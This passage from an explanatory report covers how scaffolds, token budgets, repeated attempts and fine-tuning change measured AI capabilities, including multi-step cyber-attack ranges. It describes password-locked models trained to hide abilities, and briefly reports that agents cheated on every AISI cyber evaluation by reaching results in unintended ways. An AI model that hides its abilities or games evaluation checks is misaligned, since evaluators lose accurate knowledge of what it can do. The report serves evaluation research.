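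METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. The margins of error were about six points either way, so the true gain could have been well above eight points or close to nothing. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. But METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and someone with the weights might have done better. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so it is easy to lose performance by accident.

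Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to know what people will be able to add to it later. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a forecast of how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient, and called for experiments on how well enhancements combine and for direct tests on benchmarks related to dangerous capabilities.

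*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted benchmark scores directly instead of using compute-equivalent gain. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it predicted scores of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available scaffold by January 2026. The forecast for the best scaffold reached 90% around March. In April 2026, one of the benchmark's creators, posting on the forum Hacker News as ofirpress, put the top score at 93.9%.

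The forecast for strong elicitation was therefore about right, but the one for simple scaffolds was too low, because they caught up faster than expected. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025, in a scaffold with only a command line.

### One model in several scaffolds

Early agents depended heavily on their scaffolds. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Scaffolds still make a large difference to how well much stronger models perform (Zhang and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues; Starace, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 2026; ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

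| Model | Tasks | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software (SWE-bench Pro) | 45.9%, standard scaffold | 55.4%, Claude Code | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 69.7%, original scaffold | 77.0%, automatically improved scaffold | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Research questions (GAIA, level 2) | 56%, ReAct | 84%, planner, actor and rater | Starace |
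| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, public) | 62.3%, Codex | 96.7%, Schema | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, semi-private) | 62.7%, standard scaffold | 99.9%, scaffold that keeps reasoning | ARC Prize |

These gaps have more than one cause. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and it cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them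 for the test. That seems right. A scaffold that discards a model's reasoning handicaps the model in a way that a real product need not, and the resulting score reflects under-elicitation.

Schema is more specialised. Zeng and colleagues conclude from its scores that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments and just need the right harness. But Schema includes conventional search algorithms that find efficient sequences of moves, so some of the efficiency comes from them. The model still has to work out the rules and write the program that the algorithms search.

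Starace's preregistered experiment compared three scaffolds across five models. The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other scaffolds had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop's structure. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with gaps of about 4 to 6 points.

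A sophisticated product may not beat a simple loop. METR compared scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Claude Code was no better than ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was no better than Triframe for GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. Yet Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points. That comparison used different tasks and a different baseline scaffold. METR also notes that people normally check these products' work as it goes, whereas its tasks run without human input.

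The best scaffold also depends on the model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests scaffolds built by AI agents. MiniMax M3 scored an average of 0.34 with the scaffold that Claude Opus 5.5 built, up from 0.11 with Claude Code, but two other models did worse with Opus's scaffold than with Claude Code. Each model attempted only five tasks, so solving one more would account for most of MiniMax M3's improvement.

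Small samples are a common problem in this literature. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning the same setup once could move a score by 13 points.

In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a larger set of results, covering 18 models on a public leaderboard. After allowing for price and benchmark, they found that the scaffold accounted for more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But most of their comparisons were between a scaffold written for one benchmark and a single general-purpose scaffold, and a weak general-purpose scaffold would inflate these figures.

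Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites, although the second estimate was very uncertain. A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score, so equal scores may reflect quite different abilities.

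### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

On older benchmarks, scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench. The advantage of the best scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, and later results showed signs of convergence. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, and concluded that weaker models are more affected.

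The convergence is partly arithmetic, because once a simple scaffold solves 90% of the tasks, no other scaffold can beat it by more than ten percentage points. AISI couldn't tell whether the convergence came from better models, a benchmark that had become too easy, or a delay in developing scaffolds for new models.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On the easier questions, leaving out the faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did fall, from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. On the harder questions there was no steady decline, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Schema raised the number of games won from 11 to 19 out of 21 at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort the model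 won 19 games without Schema, which again left little room for improvement, and all 21 with it.

Either trend could continue. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may build the tools they need as they go, but think scaffolds are more likely to stay important or become more so. Companies can train a model inside their own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but still relies on the software around it to report errors and preserve information.

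Scaffolds that tell a model how to think are probably the most likely to become unnecessary, because developers can train that into the weights, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. A scaffold that provides memory or access to a computer is harder to replace. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without a special game-playing scaffold, but its score fell by 37 points when the software discarded its earlier reasoning.

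## How the compute budget changes the result

Many scaffolds work partly by using more tokens. Extra tokens can also raise a score when the scaffold stays the same, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two ways to use them. In serial scaling, an agent works longer on a single attempt, so it can explore, notice mistakes and fix them. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts, so that at least one is more likely to succeed.

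### Many separate attempts

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who tries the same task only five times will see no success about 90% of the time. An ability that looks absent in a short test can therefore be quite dependable for someone who can make 100 attempts.

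A model's coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. An open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

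Brown and colleagues also point out that a model that gave every possible text some probability, however small, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. This is the triviality problem again, and one reason why latent capability needs a stated budget B.

The formula holds for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to an average. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a test and no chance on the others. Its average is 2%, from which the formula predicts that 100 attempts per task will solve 87% of the tasks, but they will solve only about 49%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model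 almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Agents' results are uneven in the same way. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. More attempts would mainly help with the remaining third.

Researchers therefore calculate coverage for each problem and then average the results. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the standard estimate

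pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With one success in ten attempts, for example, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

### Recognising a success

High coverage amounts to an ability only if the user, or a checker in the software, can pick out the successes. Someone who tries 100 passwords knows when one of them works, but someone with 100 different diagnoses, two of them right, is not much better off without a way to tell which two.

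Iyengar works out how much an imperfect checker costs. Let it accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right after k attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

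As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If the model with a 2% chance per attempt has a checker that accepts every right answer and only 2% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are still wrong, because the model produces far more wrong answers than right ones. The chance of submitting a right answer after 100 attempts is then about 50%, compared with 87% with a perfect checker, and further attempts barely improve it.

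Brown and colleagues saw such a ceiling on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the best accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same result for other models. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at 38%.

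*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference, coverage minus the real success rate, the generation-verification gap. Adding more checkers does not necessarily close it, because checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

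Successes in computer hacking are often easy to recognise, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't. But failed attempts against a real network might alert its defenders, which the formula leaves out. Automatic checks may also accept results that an agent reached in a way the test's designers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

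### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) is AISI's most detailed study of compute budgets. It tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct scaffold, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary.

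A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, though the run ended early if the model kept repeating itself. The researchers ran each task five times with software that reported whether each answer was right, and five times with software that only confirmed it had saved the answer. They then compared the final results with what the same runs had achieved by the point where a typical published test would have stopped.

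| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
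| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the existing token limits were already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came below the table's starting budget.

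The scoring favoured the models because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model had no feedback and later changed its answer. The results measure coverage within a run, which can be higher than the success rate of a product that has to give a single answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

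Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing models to resubmit added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. An ordinary user with a hard academic question usually can't supply that feedback, but a programmer with automated tests can.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget. At the highest budgets, ten runs solved 61% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, against 42% for one run. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the advantage was about three points and appeared only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Software problems need many steps, so an agent with a tenth of the tokens may run out before it makes much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than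 with one long one.

Splitting the budget seemed to help most on HealthBench, where the share of good answers rose from 50% to 78%. That figure is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and its scores were noisy, so the best result out of ten is more likely to be one that it overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the scores are as often too low as too high, but this is true of an average and not of the best result.

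### Results on hacking tasks

AISI had already found signs that the usual token limits were too low for hacking tests. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular. The study used capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a small, self-contained system and find a hidden piece of text. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is only about six of the roughly 70 tasks in AISI's suite, but they include some of the hardest.

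The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 10 million tokens and the three after that take 20 million. McFadyen and colleagues later looked at ten models on these tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

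Longer attacks need still larger budgets. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Unlike most of the scaffold improvements in the previous section, raising the limit required no technical skill from the person running the agent. Newer models also did better at the same budget: with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

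A few months later, newer models could finish the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget under 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes tests from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation. The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the agent starts with access to the network.

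### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. To calculate one, testers first measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, uses the S-shaped function σ from the first section:

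chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and how much shorter depends on β. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

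The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

AISI uses the 80% horizon for its hacking tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. At first, it calculated horizons with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. AISI estimated that, under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

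AISI then recalculated the horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens. The estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. The trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. At that ratio, a doubling time of eight months under the lower limit would be five months under the higher one.

### Why a fixed limit affects the longest tasks most

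AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This token count rose with the time a person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, it needs about 1.6 times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.7 and twice as many at 1. AISI's rounded examples are only a rough guide because they rise faster than this, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

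Suppose that every task needs one million tokens for each hour it would take a human. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, no agent can finish a task longer than two and a half hours, however skilled it is. An older agent that can manage only one-hour tasks is unaffected, but a newer agent that could manage ten-hour tasks will appear to reach only two and a half hours. The newer agent's real advantage is tenfold, but the measured advantage is only 2.5-fold. The limit therefore makes the best models look weaker and progress look slower.

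AISI's figure of 14 hours is an extrapolation, because as of May 2026 the longest task in the suite took an estimated 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote at the time that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, so the 2-hour figure is not a hard boundary. The evidence that a low limit understates the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for either number.

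Time horizons have other weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain. AISI first estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours, then changed this to 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in METR's human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the human times. AISI's results suggest that the token limit can change both the horizon and the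 trend by more than this.

### Capability as a curve

Because the result depends so much on the budget, AISI recommends reporting a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. In the notation of the first section, the curve is P(w, e, b) plotted against the budget b, with the weights w and the elicitation e held fixed.

McFadyen and colleagues draw the curve from one set of long runs. On pass-or-fail tasks, each run counts as 0 until the agent first succeeds and as 1 from then on. The curve is the average over all runs. If it is still rising at the token limit, more runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

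To judge whether a curve has flattened, they compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

(score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

If the score rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

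A plateau applies only to the setup tested. It may come from a poor scaffold, and spending the tokens differently might get past it. A curve of this kind also cannot fall, because it keeps counting a success after the agent has abandoned the right answer, so it would miss cases where a real product gets worse as it works for longer.

Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including developers' documents and public leaderboards, and found that 69% did not state the token limit, if any.

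### Where more compute does little

All six models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment plateaued on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. The reason isn't clear. The questions may depend mostly on medical knowledge, which longer reasoning can't supply, or the grader may not have given better answers higher scores.

AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak, late or missing. This fits the results on HealthBench and most of the hacking tasks. It fits software less well, since METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its time horizon, even though software tasks offer plenty of feedback.

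Tasks that call for judgement are also difficult to check. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result isn't direct evidence about token budgets, but an agent that can't tell a useful design from a useless one is unlikely to improve with more attempts.

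Newer models don't use compute better on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that they generally solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but their token savings were less regular. AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator who tests only the tasks an older model failed would miss these losses.

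### Choosing a budget and paying for it

AISI is working on what it calls a "minimum informative budget", the amount of compute beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. Suppose a model solves tasks of up to four hours with 10 million tokens, up to eight hours with 20 million, and no longer ones with 40 or 80 million. Its minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens. With a smaller budget, the model may fail a task only because it runs out of tokens.

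The evaluator in this example had to do runs at 40 and 80 million tokens to learn that 20 million was enough. That budget may be too small for the next model, since newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. AISI is therefore also trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which this cost is lowest.

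The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too low to show the limit of a model's ability. For example, if runs costing $2 succeed 10% of the time, each success costs $20 on average. If runs costing $10 succeed 40% of the time, each success costs $25. The $2 budget is cheaper per success, but a single run is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

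Individual runs are fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 a run. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average price, and an evaluator has to pay this again for every model and every scaffold. An attacker interested in a single task pays much less, since 100 attempts at $10 each cost $1,000.

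The most demanding tests use more compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

AISI has released a tool called optstop, which reduces the number of repeated runs by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The reduction depends on how many runs the evaluator had planned, and the tool doesn't shorten individual runs. It also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

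## Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches a new one

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a better prompt or a larger token budget, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

The difference matters when a model's weights are released or stolen. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has. Teaching it a new one takes more information, and the amount is more predictable.

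### How fine-tuning works as elicitation

In supervised fine-tuning, an evaluator collects demonstrations (problems paired with good answers) and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give those answers. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers instead of demonstrations. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely.

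GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. It adjusts the model in proportion to

(score − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore only start from problems the model sometimes gets right, which is one reason to suspect that it mostly brings out existing abilities.

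*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, though, that both demonstrations and reinforcement learning can teach a new ability or bring out an existing one. Good demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, but they don't always. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model already does, especially if the training penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

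### Signs that the ability was already there

If a model needs little training, that is one sign that it already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues give the example that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?" For a model that can add, a single demonstration may be enough to show which kind of reply the user wants, whereas a model that can't add needs many more.

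*Bits That Count* applies excess description length, the measure of absorbed information described earlier, to several families of models. When a model already had an ability, a single example often brought out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of weights that training may change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, which seems too little to contain a complex new skill.

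According to Donoway and colleagues, if a model already has an ability, the information it absorbs per example falls steadily as the training set grows. If the ability is new, this amount may rise at first, because the model has to see most parts of the task before it can handle the whole. Learning the required answer format can distort this pattern, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

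The researchers also tested cause and effect. First teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. The later training looked like elicitation, as it should if the measure works.

These signs are not conclusive. A model may learn a simple new rule from a few examples, so needing little training doesn't prove that it already had the ability. The theory behind the measure also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, while much of the current debate is about reinforcement learning.

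Transfer to untrained tasks is another sign that fine-tuning brought out an existing ability. If fine-tuning on demonstrations of algebra also improves a model's geometry, the model probably knew the geometry already, because the demonstrations contained none. But models can also generalise from something they have just learned, so transfer is better evidence of an existing ability when the two tasks have little in common.

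### Models that need a password

Researchers can test elicitation methods by first hiding an ability in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

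On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. The ability was certainly present here, and training showed both expected signs of this by needing few examples and transferring across subjects.

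Poor demonstrations limited the results. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will grow as models become better at a task than the people and models available to demonstrate it.

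Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to learn from. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that training rarely found a right answer to reward. It failed completely with models locked to produce random text.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared methods for eliciting abilities that had been deliberately hidden in models. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompting partly recovered the abilities. Activation steering, which alters the signals inside a network while it runs, did little.

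Hidden abilities are probably easier to recover in these artificial models than in real ones. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a real model may fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues had also just trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. And because the locked models imitated a weaker model's attempts at the same tasks, reinforcement learning could start from real attempts, which may not be true of a real model.

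How researchers hide the ability also affects how many examples it takes to unlock it. In a toy task with very small networks, models that had learned the password rule from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it afterwards. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on models that are so easy to unlock is weak evidence that a method would work on more capable ones.

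Failures on these models are more informative than successes. If weak demonstrations can't fully recover an ability that researchers hid with a simple rule, an evaluator shouldn't count on them to recover one hidden in a more complicated way.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, and allowed each model hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem.

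The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

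Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but lose some of them. The base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had consistently higher coverage than its base model.

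#### Lucky answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. With enough attempts, a model can easily be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

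Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if another language model also judged the reasoning to be correct. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

This objection weakens the evidence from mathematics more than that from programming, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They had also read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. But six problems are a small sample, and the model Wen and colleagues used to check reasoning makes mistakes, so neither check is conclusive.

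Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rewarding right answers encourages sound reasoning. Let p be the share of a model's attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, β the chance when it is faulty, and s the standard deviation of the scores. With many attempts per problem, the average GRPO adjustment is

- (1 − p)(α − β)/s for correct reasoning
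- −p(α − β)/s for faulty reasoning.

If correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a right answer, reinforcement learning favours correct reasoning even when it checks only the answers. However, it can make correct reasoning more common only if the model already produces some. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities.

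#### Longer training

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and found that their models beat the base models across a wide range of attempt counts, including on some tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had. They also found that the improvement depended on the length of training and on how good the base model already was at the task.

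NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from longer reinforcement learning shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance stagnated or began to fall.

#### Tasks that need several steps

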